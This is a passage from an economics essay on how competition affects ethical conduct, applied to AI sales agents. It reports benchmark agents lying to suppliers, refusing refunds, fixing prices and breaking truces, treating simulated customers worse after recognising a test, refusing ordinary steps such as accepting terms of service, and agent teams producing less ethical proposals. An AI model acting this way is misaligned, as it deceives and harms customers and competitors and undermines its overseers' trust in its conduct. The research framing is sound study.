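Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which suggests that markets don't quickly remove every firm that earns less than it could. Chad Syverson's review *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. A well-run ethical firm could therefore absorb a cost of a few percent and still outperform many of its competitors.

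Syverson also found that more productive firms are more likely to survive, so competition does eliminate inefficient firms, but slowly and incompletely. Efficiency protects an ethical firm only while its rivals are less efficient. A dishonest lender that copied the honest lender's methods would have the same low costs without the ethical constraints.

Foundation-owned companies show that firms can do well without owners who press for profit. Foundations control the Danish brewer Carlsberg and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, and since nobody can buy a foundation, a hostile takeover is practically impossible. In *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004), Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose compared such companies with others on the Copenhagen stock exchange and found that they performed no worse. This suggests that a company can operate without the threat of takeover and not fall behind,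 which would let its owner keep a costly constraint. It doesn't show that ethical constraints cost little, because a foundation can own a company that pursues profit as hard as any other.

### When an ethical firm disappears

Competition forces an ethical firm to close when it keeps losing money and nobody will cover the losses. Suppose new lenders keep entering the market until dishonest ones earn only 8 percent, the least that investors will accept. If honesty lowers a lender's return by 10 percentage points, an honest lender loses 2 percent of its capital a year and must eventually close. Closure is most likely where entry is cheap, borrowers can't tell honest loans from dishonest ones, and the honest lender is no more efficient than its rivals.

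If honesty costs only one percentage point, the honest lender earns 7 percent. An owner who accepts that return and reinvests it can keep the lender open indefinitely, unless a run of bad luck exhausts its reserves. Its market share would still shrink if the market grew by 8 percent a year, but a small lender would take about 75 years to lose half its share.

A lender that depends on outside investors has much less time, because those investors require a return above 7 percent. They may withhold new capital, replace the management or sell to a buyer who expects to earn more. The lender could then keep its name, staff and AI agent, and drop only the instruction to sell honestly.

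## Whether competition changes the conduct of ethical sellers

A lender can also stop selling honestly without a takeover, if its existing owner sees profits shrink and decides that honesty has become too expensive. Economists disagree about whether stronger competition makes this more likely. The answer depends largely on how owners weigh money against ethics, and on whether an honest seller can keep its customers by cutting its price.

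### Ethics as something owners pay for

Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that competition often spreads conduct that people blame on greed, such as child labour, manipulated company earnings and bribery. He assumes that a firm's owner values ethical conduct but treats it as a normal good, which people buy less of when their income falls.

In the bribery case, importers pay customs officials to charge less than the full tariff. Suppose the tariff on a shipment is $100, and a $40 bribe avoids all of it. An honest importer earns $80 per shipment and could earn $140 by bribing. Then rivals start to bribe and cut their prices by $60. If the honest importer matches those prices, it earns only $20, while bribing would bring its earnings back to $80. Honesty costs $60 per shipment both before and after the price cut, but the owner can less easily afford it after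 income has fallen to a quarter of what it was. An importer that earned only $50 per shipment at the start would now lose $10 on each one, so it would have to bribe or close.

Shleifer adds that such bribes are hard to detect because both sides gain, so neither has a reason to report them. In some countries, senior officials also sell the posts that bring in bribes, and honest candidates can't afford to buy these posts.

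He nonetheless expects competition to promote ethical behaviour in the long run, because it drives innovation and growth, and richer societies will pay more for ethics through what people buy and the laws they enforce. He also thinks that as people grow richer, their moral views become less tribal.

Some evidence supports this reply. Bartling, Valero and Weber varied consumers' incomes in a laboratory market and found that rising income increased the share of socially responsible purchases. Edmonds and Pavcnik, in *International Trade and Child Labor*, found less child labour in countries that trade more. For an average country, 10 percent more openness to trade goes with about 7 percent less child labour. Countries that trade more also tend to be richer, so income may explain much of the difference.

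But growth may not raise the income of the owner under pressure. Customers and voters get richer over decades, while the honest importer earns $20 per shipment for as long as its rivals bribe. Shleifer himself doubts that a subcontractor who refuses to hire children can survive until shoppers care who makes their shoes. His reply gives a reason to expect stricter laws and pickier customers eventually, but little reason to expect owners to keep acting ethically in the meantime.

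### The replacement argument

An owner who gives in can fall back on the replacement argument, that someone else would have made the trade anyway. Arms sellers and doctors who overprescribe opioids use it, and so do AI developers. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, identify three premises behind it:

- Sellers would like to act ethically but would lose market share by doing so.
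- They care about the consequences of what they do.
- Customers prefer what the unethical seller offers. The harm may fall on someone else, the customers may be giving in to temptation, or they may not know what they are buying.

Borrowers who compare only monthly payments don't see how much interest a longer loan adds. Suppose an honest lender explains the extra interest to 100 applicants who would otherwise have taken the six-year loan. Seventy choose a shorter loan, and 30 go to a rival that hides the interest. The replacement argument excuses a dishonest sale only if the customer would have suffered the same harm elsewhere, which is true only of the 30.

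People seem to act on the argument. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) in which participants could take €10 or give it up to save a mouse. Many more people took the money when the mouse survived only if all eight people in a group gave it up than when each person decided a mouse's fate alone. They also cite an experiment by Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in which the argument had less influence when there was a strong social norm against the harmful act.

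### A model in which competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole show that more competition does not necessarily make sellers less ethical, even if all three premises of the replacement argument are true.

In their model, each seller chooses a price p and a level of ethics a. More ethical conduct may raise the cost of each sale, c(a). It may also put customers off, and φ(a) is the discount that would make up for this. Customers therefore respond to a net price, p̂ = p + φ(a), and the seller's sales D depend only on its own net price and its rivals'. Each sale has an effect W(a) on society, and the seller gives this effect a weight α relative to profit. The seller may also care about the effects of its rivals' sales, but its own ethics change those only through the net price. Leaving them out, the seller maximises:

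V = [p̂ − φ(a) − c(a) + αW(a)] × D(p̂)

A seller that is free to set its price can become more ethical and cut the price just enough to keep p̂ the same. Its sales then don't change, so the best level of ethics is the one that makes the bracket largest:

αW′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

The left side is the value the seller places on being slightly more ethical, and the right side is what that costs per sale. Competition affects how many customers the seller has and how easily they leave, but D no longer appears in the equation.

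Suppose hiding the extra interest makes a loan seem $60 more attractive, and a lender's owner would give up $100 of profit to spare a borrower the surprise. The owner discloses the interest, cuts the loan fee by $60 and sells as many loans as before. The owner prefers this whether the lender would otherwise make $500 or $70 on each loan. An owner who would give up only $40 hides the interest in both cases, and would do so even as a monopolist.

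Competition makes a seller lose more customers by being honest, but it also makes each customer less profitable. For example, a lender might disclose slightly more without changing its fee, making its loans seem $1 worse. If its most profitable margin was $500 per loan, it loses about 0.2 percent of its customers. If competition had already reduced that margin to $100, it loses about 1 percent. Either way, it gives up about $1 of profit per customer.

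Shleifer reaches a different conclusion partly because his owners care less about ethics when they are poorer. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, α, the weight a seller puts on ethics, stays the same however little the firm earns. If α falls with profit, competition again makes sellers less ethical. This seems more likely for a family that lives off a single firm than for a shareholder with many other investments, who hardly becomes poorer when one firm's margins shrink.

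### When an honest seller cannot cut its price

The honest lender kept its customers by offering a $60 discount. If a regulator fixes the fee, the lender can't offer a discount and can attract more borrowers only by disclosing less. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model of this case, where sellers are similar and every customer buys from one of them, more competition makes sellers less ethical if customers prefer misconduct and more ethical if customers value ethics. When customers prefer misconduct, a higher fixed price also makes sellers less ethical, because each customer gained by misconduct brings in more profit.

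Vehicle emissions testing resembles the fixed-price case. Drivers want their cars to pass, and garages have little room to compete on price. Even a free test would hardly make up for an expensive repair. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel studied such garages in *Competition and Illicit Quality*, a working paper that led to an article in 2013. Garages with more rivals nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. The higher pass rates could partly reflect local differences in cars and drivers. The lost customers are more direct evidence that a garage loses business by being strict when drivers can easily go elsewhere.

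Even without regulation, a firm can't keep selling below cost. If competition reduces the lender's usual profit to $50 per loan, a $60 discount means losing $10 on each one. The owner would still be willing to give up $100 per loan for honesty, but the firm would run out of money. Dewatripont and Tirole prove that when customers prefer misconduct, intensifying competition pushes every seller's conduct towards that of the least ethical for-profit firm. A single for-profit entrant can have this effect on a market that previously had only nonprofits.

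A 2005 study by Arnould, Bertrand and Hallock, cited by Dewatripont and Tirole, offers some support. It found that nonprofit hospitals facing more for-profit competition gave more weight to financial results when setting their managers' pay and deciding whether to replace them.

As long as ethical sellers can cut prices without losing money, they don't necessarily end up smaller than their rivals. In one version of the model, each ethical firm has a larger market share than each unethical one if there are enough unethical firms. Ethical owners accept thinner margins to win customers away from sellers who would treat those customers worse. Selection would then favour ethical firms, at least until competition pushed prices down to cost.

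### Owners who follow rules or care about their image

In the model, an owner cares twice as much about 2,000 misleading sales as about 1,000. Some owners instead think misleading customers is equally wrong however many are misled. Such an owner weighs a fixed moral objection against the firm's total gain from dishonesty. At $60 per loan, that gain is $60,000 a year for a lender with 1,000 loans and $600,000 for one with 10,000.

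For these owners, the effect of competition depends on how it changes each firm's size. If it leads each firm to sell more, dishonesty becomes more tempting. If new firms enter and split the same customers, each has less to gain from dishonesty, and the owners may become more ethical. Dewatripont and Tirole also consider owners who follow Kant and choose as if all their rivals would do the same. Competition doesn't change those owners' conduct.

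Other owners mainly want to look ethical. Dewatripont and Tirole mention in a footnote that the model would need an extra term for these owners, but don't work out how competition would affect that term.

### Mice, donations and fair products

The best-known experiment on markets and morals is *Morals and Markets* (2013), by Armin Falk and Nora Szech. Participants could earn money by letting a mouse die. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, and the researchers bought and cared for those that participants saved. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46 percent of the 124 people who decided alone accepted €10 or less for a mouse's life. When a seller and a buyer bargained over how to split €20, which they received only if the mouse died, 72 percent of sellers accepted €10 or less. In a market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76 percent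 of sellers did.

But the people who decided alone decided only once, while the pairs bargained for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the effects of bargaining and repetition. Their participants could share 20 Swiss francs with a partner or have the researchers donate 60 francs towards surgery for a leprosy patient in India. The table shows how many accepted 10 francs or less for themselves instead of the donation. For the ten-round versions, it counts anyone who did so at least once.

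| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Individual decision | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one individual decision with ten rounds of bargaining gives a gap of about 33 percentage points, somewhat more than the 26 points that Falk and Szech found. When the number of rounds was the same, the market made no statistically significant difference. Ten rounds gave people more chances to accept a low price, and most of those who changed their minds between rounds accepted one at some point. Repetition also lowered people's typical price. About 57 percent had a median choice of 10 francs or less over the ten rounds, whether or not they were in a market.

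A market in which sellers choose both price and conduct is a closer test of Dewatripont and Tirole's model. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, let firms choose between a cheap product that harmed a third party and a costlier one that did less harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers persistently avoided the harmful product, and the less harmful one sold at a higher price. Its market share was nearly 50 percent, according to an interview with Bartling published by the University of Zurich. Dewatripont and Tirole point out that concern for the third parties did not fall with more competition, which is what their model predicts.

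Culture and social norms mattered more. Bartling and colleagues found the harmful product considerably more common in China than in Switzerland. But when participants in China discussed its effects beforehand, the fair product's share rose to nearly 50 percent there too. Consumers in both countries showed less social concern in the market than people did in similar individual decisions, though the difference was much smaller in Switzerland.

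Because results can depend so much on an experiment's design, *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) tested 45 designs at once. Independent research teams each proposed an online experiment with a competitive and a non-competitive version, and 18,123 people took part, about 400 per design. In one design, participants earned £0.10 for each puzzle they reported solving. The competitive version added a £0.70 bonus for reporting more than a randomly chosen rival, and the researchers measured how much people exaggerated.

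On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral. When Huber and colleagues analysed all the designs in the same way, the effect was about −0.09 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.14 to −0.03). If half of people would meet some standard of honesty without competition, an effect of this size would reduce that share to about 47 percent.

The effect also varied widely between designs. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.17, about twice the average effect. If they follow a bell curve, competition would make people behave better in roughly three designs out of ten. Three features of the designs, such as whether they measured cheating or donations, explained only about 6 percent of this variation. The half of the designs that other teams rated higher showed no clear effect when analyzed separately. Any single experiment,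 including the one with the mice, is therefore weak evidence about competition in general.

### Principals who write instructions for AI

A principal that instructs its AI makes much the same choice as a seller in Dewatripont and Tirole's model, except that one instruction can govern every sale. A lender can keep that instruction if it can offset the cost of honesty with a lower price and still break even. AI may help at first. If agents save a lender $200 per loan before rivals have them, it can afford a $60 discount. Once rivals use the same agents and cut their own fees, that extra margin disappears. An army has no price to cut, so it is more like a garage with a fixed fee.

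The model also assumes that the cost of ethics rises in proportion to sales. The $60 of appeal lost on every loan does, but testing an AI agent for honesty may cost about the same however many loans the agent sells. A $1 million test costs $1 per loan for a lender with a million loans and $100 per loan for one with 10,000. Competition that divides the market among many small lenders would then make honesty more expensive per loan, unless the lenders can rent an agent that its developer has already tested.

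The experiments apply less directly. Their participants chose for themselves, for small sums, and soon after learning whom they might harm. A manager who edits an agent's instructions may never meet an applicant, and the experiments don't show whether that distance makes it easier to give in. The effect of repetition might be more relevant. A lender that reviews its agent's instructions every month has twelve chances a year to drop the one about honesty. A lender that deletes it may never reconsider, whereas participants who gave in could choose differently in the next round.

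Replacing human staff with AI could also reduce honesty even if competition stays the same. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, employees who care about ethics accept lower pay to work for an ethical firm, which makes ethical conduct cheaper even under the most intense competition. Suppose sales staff would work for $20 less per loan if they could sell honestly. A lender that replaces them with an intent-aligned agent loses that saving, because the agent costs the same whether or not it sells honestly. If the owner would give up only $50 per loan for honesty, the $60 discount was worth offering with human staff, when its net cost was $40, but isn't with the agent. A value-aligned agent that refused to mislead applicants would make dishonesty costly again, at least for a lender that could not easily replace it.

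## Which ethical constraints cost an AI agent money

The $60 that honesty costs the lender on each loan is an invented figure, and real costs vary with the constraint. Refunding a wrongly charged fee costs the lender the amount of the fee, while a ban on lying may cost it a lot or nothing.

### Five effects on profit

Forbidding an action costs the principal what that action would have earned, minus what the best permitted alternative earns. For example, if an honest pitch for a loan brings in as much as a misleading one, a ban on misleading pitches costs nothing.

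Other constraints affect profit differently. Suppose that before a lender constrains its agent, it makes 1,000 loans a year and earns $500 on each. The figures below are hypothetical and show each effect separately.

| Effect | Example | Change in yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Forgone gain | The agent may not hide the extra interest on longer loans | −$60,000 |
| Direct outlay | The agent refunds a $100 fee to 30 borrowers it overcharged | −$3,000 |
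| Delay | A manager checks every offer, and 40 applicants go elsewhere while they wait | −$20,000 |
| Wrongly refused work | The agent mistakes 10 honest applicants for fraudsters | −$5,000 |
| Saving | The agent warns off 5 applicants who would have defaulted, at a loss of $4,000 each | +$20,000 |

Together these constraints cost $68,000, or about 14 percent of profit. The lender can reduce some of that without lowering its standards, because delay and wrongful refusals come from slow or inaccurate checks, which better AI should improve. But forgone gains could grow, because an agent that is more persuasive when honest is probably also more persuasive when it lies.

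Some costs are also easier for a manager to notice than others. Refunds appear in the accounts, but nobody records the loans an agent would have sold by lying. A manager looking for savings may therefore cut refunds first, even if another constraint costs twenty times as much.

### A year with a vending machine

Much of the evidence on what AI agents gain by misbehaving comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests agents by having them run small businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2* simulation, an agent starts with $500 and a vending machine and has one year to make as much money as it can. It finds wholesalers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

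Vending-Bench Arena adds competition. Several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance.

The standing instructions say that an agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", and nobody tells these agents to behave ethically. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined the Arena's instructions and found nothing about conduct in either direction. The results therefore reflect differences in the models' default behavior, along with every other difference between the models. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the benchmark as a test of reliability over long periods, so a perfectly honest agent can score badly because it fails to restock.

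### Better conduct and lower earnings

In May 2026, a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to show that good conduct costs an agent money. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that the model earned much less than Opus 4.7. It still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models, and it no longer lied about paying refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

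Several of Opus 4.8's failures had little to do with ethics. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. In the Arena, it priced a Coke well above its competitors' prices and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped.

Opus 4.8's weak bargaining is harder to classify. Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, but it also invented quotes from other suppliers, so honesty may explain part of the difference. The losses to scams could also be an indirect cost of honesty, if the training that made Opus 4.8 more honest also made it more trusting. Andon Labs found one cause that seems unrelated to conduct. Opus 4.8 earned much more when it was set to reason less, though still not as much as Opus 4.7. Andon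 Labs suspects that long reasoning filled the model's working memory, which forced it to condense its records more often and lose details.

However, Andon Labs reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the Arena while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding every customer who asked. Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests and paid none. GPT-5.5 behaved more ethically than Opus 4.7, but it did take part in some price cartels.

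The pattern is even less clear with later models. The balances in this table are from solo play and come from the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Andon Labs' reports of conduct cover both solo and Arena runs.

| Model | Solo balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
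| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented quotes, paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and paid refunds, but joined some cartels |

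Astra, which never lied, earned the most. GPT-5.5 paid every refund and earned the least, but it is also the oldest OpenAI model in the table, so its low balance is probably due more to its age than to its refunds. Astra might have earned even more if it had lied.

Refusing to fix prices can't explain why Opus 5.5 made $1,947 less than Opus 5. Opus 5.5 did consider and reject collusion about thirty times, but the $1,947 gap is between balances from solo runs, where an agent has no competitors to collude with.

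### What refusing refunds was worth

It is better to estimate the cost of a constraint for one kind of conduct at a time. Refunds are the easiest to estimate because each one is for a set amount of money.

In an Arena round in July, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Andon Labs reported that Sol paid $655 in refunds and Opus 5 paid $8.54, so Sol came first despite refunding far more. Andon Labs estimated that refusing refunds was worth at most about $424 a run, or roughly 6 percent of a $7,000 balance.

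Opus 5 made an average of $11,182 on its own, but several press reports gave that figure as its result in this round, which would make it the clear winner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) called it a record for competitive play, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) called it the highest balance among the three competitors.

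An earlier model, Opus 4.6, put a similar value on refusing refunds. Its review of the year, quoted by Claude World, listed "Refund Avoidance" as a success that had saved hundreds of dollars. The model's solo balance was about $8,000.

If honest lenders in a market growing by 10 percent a year lost 6 percent of their profit this way, it would take them more than 350 years to fall from 90 percent of the market to half. But an owner who sees $424 of avoidable refunds in the accounts can stop paying them the same day.

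The same expense takes a larger share of profit from a less profitable business. Li and colleagues found that 12 models made an average profit of $1,447 in the Arena, compared with $3,076 when operating alone. If an agent with the average Arena profit had owed $424 in refunds, it would have given up 29 percent of that profit.

The simulation may also overstate what a seller gains by refusing refunds. Andon Labs lists weather, season and price among the factors that affect sales, but doesn't mention how the agent has treated earlier customers. If cheated customers keep buying, the seller can't recover the cost of a refund through repeat business.

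### What lies to suppliers were worth

Lying to suppliers probably earned more than refusing refunds, because a lower wholesale price raises the profit on every later sale. Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you". It had bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. Claude World reports that the claim won a 40 percent price cut.

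In the July round, the agents were paying $1.50 for drinks they could sell for about $2.15. A 40 percent discount would lower the cost to $0.90 and raise the profit on each bottle from $0.65 to $1.25. An agent that had to be honest would give up that whole gain only if honest bargaining got it no discount.

In a case described by Andon Labs, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus then falsely told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. Opus saved $0.35 per soda, or 26 percent, but nobody knows whether the second supplier would have agreed to $1.00 without the lie.

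Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context (the text it could see when it wrote) or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Honest mistakes about prices are common, so a looser definition would have made every model look worse.

GPT-6 Astra's record suggests that an agent can do very well without such lies. This may be because suppliers cannot check a quote and must decide how far to believe it. The cost of honesty then depends partly on how many other agents lie. If they all invent quotes, suppliers have good reason to ignore every quote, and an honest agent with a real one loses the discount it deserves.

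### What price-fixing was worth

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that all three agents collude by selling drinks for at least $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

Suppose the three machines together sell 300 bottles a week and customers always choose the cheapest. If all three keep to $2.15 and split sales equally, each earns $65. If Sol cuts its price by one cent, it could take all 300 sales and earn $192. If the others then respond with their own cuts until all three charge $1.60, each earns $10.

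A ban on price-fixing therefore costs an agent $55 a week if the cartel would have held, and nothing if it would have collapsed. These figures exclude any penalty a competition authority might impose for colluding. The ban can even be an advantage when others collude, because the cartel's price leaves the agent plenty of room to undercut it, and an agent that never agreed to a minimum price breaks no promise by charging $2.14.

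Cartels in the Arena often collapsed. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 price truces in the July tests, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 still finished second.

In an earlier set of five Arena games, reported in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 sometimes accepted and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 finished behind both. By September, when none of the three models in the Arena colluded, their average balances were $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930, all higher than the best balance in July. The September models were newer, so the comparison doesn't show that collusion lowers profits, but the agents didn't need it to make money.

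### Caution and wrongly refused work

An agent can also lose money by being too careful. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 Andon Labs test that bears on this, though that wasn't its purpose. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service, spent only $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing.

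Astra still came first, because all 15 businesses lost money and Astra's lost only $89 on average. Andon Labs' results page, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, lists one business that lost $503 after making two sales and another that lost $18 after making none. Over 77 hours, doing little lost less money than trying and failing, but over a year, a business that cannot accept a website's terms would probably do worse than one that can.

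The test also had ethical rules, including easy refunds and a ban on contacting strangers to sell to them. Since these rules applied to every business, the results can't show what they cost.

Excessive suspicion can also lose an agent money. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, says that Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it. It treated failed suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly. This suspicion isn't an ethical constraint, but a lender's agent that saw possible fraud in every application would lose good customers in much the same way.

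Agents that know they are in a simulation may also treat people differently than they would in a real business. Andon Labs found Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a refund because the customer was part of the simulation. The money agents save by cheating simulated customers is therefore better evidence of how much misconduct would earn than of how often agents would cheat real customers.

### Misconduct in 2,583 emails

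To study misconduct across models, Li and colleagues classified 2,583 emails that agents sent one another in 20 Arena games involving 13 models. An email counted as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion, whether or not it had any effect. One AI model judged the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records.

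By this measure, 12.6 percent of the emails were misaligned. About three-quarters of the agents sent at least one misaligned email during a game. With two other AI judges, from different companies, the share of emails judged misaligned was 11.5 and 10.4 percent.

About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, but many of these may have been mistakes. The main judge did not confirm intent to deceive in any of the 131 such emails that had a summary of the agent's reasoning. The summaries may omit some intentions, but most of the false claims were about payments or deliveries the agent had supposedly made, which an agent could misremember.

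Preventing a mistake takes the agent time to check its claims, but unlike forbidding a profitable lie, it does not require the principal to give up any gain. Only about a fifth of the emails with checkable claims came straight after a relevant check. Checking more often might not be enough, since in 73 percent of the false claims about payments, the agent had looked at the bank records within the previous simulated day. An agent also has to use the right record and read it correctly, and telling it to "be honest" does not teach it how.

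Li and colleagues also asked whether more capable models misbehave more. They ranked 12 models by the profit each made alone and found essentially no correlation with the share of each model's Arena emails that were misaligned (ρ = −0.07, where 0 means no correlation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

This does not show that cheating is unprofitable. Profit in solo play measures how well a model runs a business without rivals, so it excludes any gains from deceiving them. Even a correlation between cheating and Arena profit would be hard to interpret. If skilled models earn $5,000 honestly and $5,500 by cheating, while weak ones earn $500 honestly and $1,000 by cheating, then cheating is worth $500 to every model. But if half the models in each group cheat, cheating will correlate only weakly with profit.

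Other agents' conduct was a better predictor of misconduct. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. Low stock was also associated with 1.58 times the odds of misconduct, though the link was weaker when the other judges classified the emails. Falling revenue had no clear link to misconduct. These are correlations, but if misconduct does provoke more misconduct, an honest agent would face more lies in a market full of dishonest agents, and its principal would have more reason to loosen its instructions. How pressure to win affects an agent's conduct is a separate question from how much its honesty costs.

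Eugene Soltes of Harvard, Lukas Petersson and Harper Jung drew on the same Arena games in *Robber bots* (2026). Li and colleagues say that paper gives examples of misconduct but does not measure how common misconduct is. Petersson runs Andon Labs and co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent of each other or of the company's own reports.

### The same model under different conditions

Comparing agents that run on the same model removes many of the differences that make the vending results hard to interpret. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same twelve tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Ten of the tasks required business proposals and were based on cases in which American regulators had punished companies. One of these, about increasing a regional bank's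 profits, drew on discriminatory lending by Countrywide Financial. The other two tasks required software.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than single agents on business goals but 2.92 points lower on ethics, on a scale from 1 to 7. Only about 22 percent of the ethics difference arose because single agents refused the work more often, which earned a perfect ethics score and a low business score. When one member of a team refused, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Among proposals that did the work, those from single agents still scored 2.27 points higher on ethics.

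For a principal, this means the same model can become more useful and less ethical when its work is reorganised, even if nobody changes its instructions. The finding does not show how often ethics costs money, because Shen and colleagues designed the tasks to contain a conflict. In one task, the agents recommended news articles, and the researchers had given false articles more views on average than true ones. In another, treating a hospital patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, so saving money meant missing cases of sepsis.

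The business scores also leave out some of the costs of misconduct. The judges rated proposals on six measures, including innovation, cost savings and the value they would create. None of the measures covered the risk of a fine, although each proposal task was based on conduct that regulators had punished.

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, came closer to measuring how much a single ethical rule reduces an agent's performance. They trained agents by trial and error to play Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and earns points for achievements. Some agents had no ethical rule. Others lost points in training for killing harmless animals, an easy source of food, but could farm instead.

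The unconstrained agents killed at least one harmless animal in 95 percent of games and scored about 37 points. Agents that almost never killed one scored about 31, so strict compliance lowered the score by roughly 16 percent. Agents trained to kill at most one animal per game scored only about 8 percent below the unconstrained agents. Allowing two or four kills did not raise the score further, which suggests that the first kill added far more to the score than later ones.

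Costs like these could make small exceptions tempting. If a lender's first misleading sentence attracts most of the customers that a fully dishonest pitch would, the lender can recover much of the cost of honesty while keeping most of its rules, and nearly everything its agent writes would still look honest.

Another rule in the game barely lowered agents' scores. It forbade them to kill hostile creatures from a distance, which even unconstrained agents hardly ever did. One version of the training still lowered the score by about 1.5 points with no gain in safety, because the researchers had specified its ethical standard badly, fitting it to games with almost no violations.

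The 16 percent is a loss of points in one game, averaged over three training runs for each method, and the agents had no competitors. They also learned to play with the rule in place. A business agent that receives a new ethical instruction after training may be worse at finding permitted alternatives, which would make the instruction more expensive to follow. It could cost less if the agent is a language model that can already sell honestly in many ways.

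### Testing one instruction

A fair test of an ethical instruction's cost would run the same model with and without it, against the same competitors. In the Arena, researchers could tell the agent to pay every valid refund in half the runs, then compare final balances. They would also have to check that the agent followed the instruction, since one it ignored would appear to cost nothing. Separate runs with instructions to be honest with suppliers and to avoid price-fixing would show which constraint caused any loss.

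Such a test might need many runs because balances vary so much. The Andon Labs leaderboard lists Opus 5's solo average with a margin of ±$2,094. If that margin is the standard deviation between runs, researchers would need about 380 runs with the instruction and 380 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting a $424 difference at the 5 percent significance level. At September's prices, those 760 runs would cost about $80,000 with GPT-6 Sol and $360,000 with Opus 5.5. The test would be far cheaper with a model whose balances vary less. GPT-5.6 Terra's margin is ±$373, so on the same assumption about a dozen runs of each kind would be enough.

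## How pressure to win weakens an ethical instruction inside the AI

A lender can keep its instruction to sell honestly and still end up with an agent that misleads applicants. This could happen if the lender retrains the agent on its most successful sales pitches, or gives it a sales target it can't reach honestly. The lender may not notice, because sales go up. Because the lender still wants honest sales, such an agent is no longer intent-aligned, and the convergence claim doesn't cover it.

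### Training that rewards whatever wins

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay true to the source, such as the product description.

For each product, politician or article, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated customers, voters or users chose between them. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways, neither of which rewards or penalises honesty. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the version that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that produced it. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought.

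The trained models beat their untrained originals by modest margins. After training with text feedback, Qwen's social media posts won 57.5 percent of head-to-head comparisons, where 50 percent would be a tie. Llama's sales pitches won about 56 percent with either training method, but Qwen's barely improved.

GPT-4o then checked the texts for five kinds of misconduct. The table gives the share of texts it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

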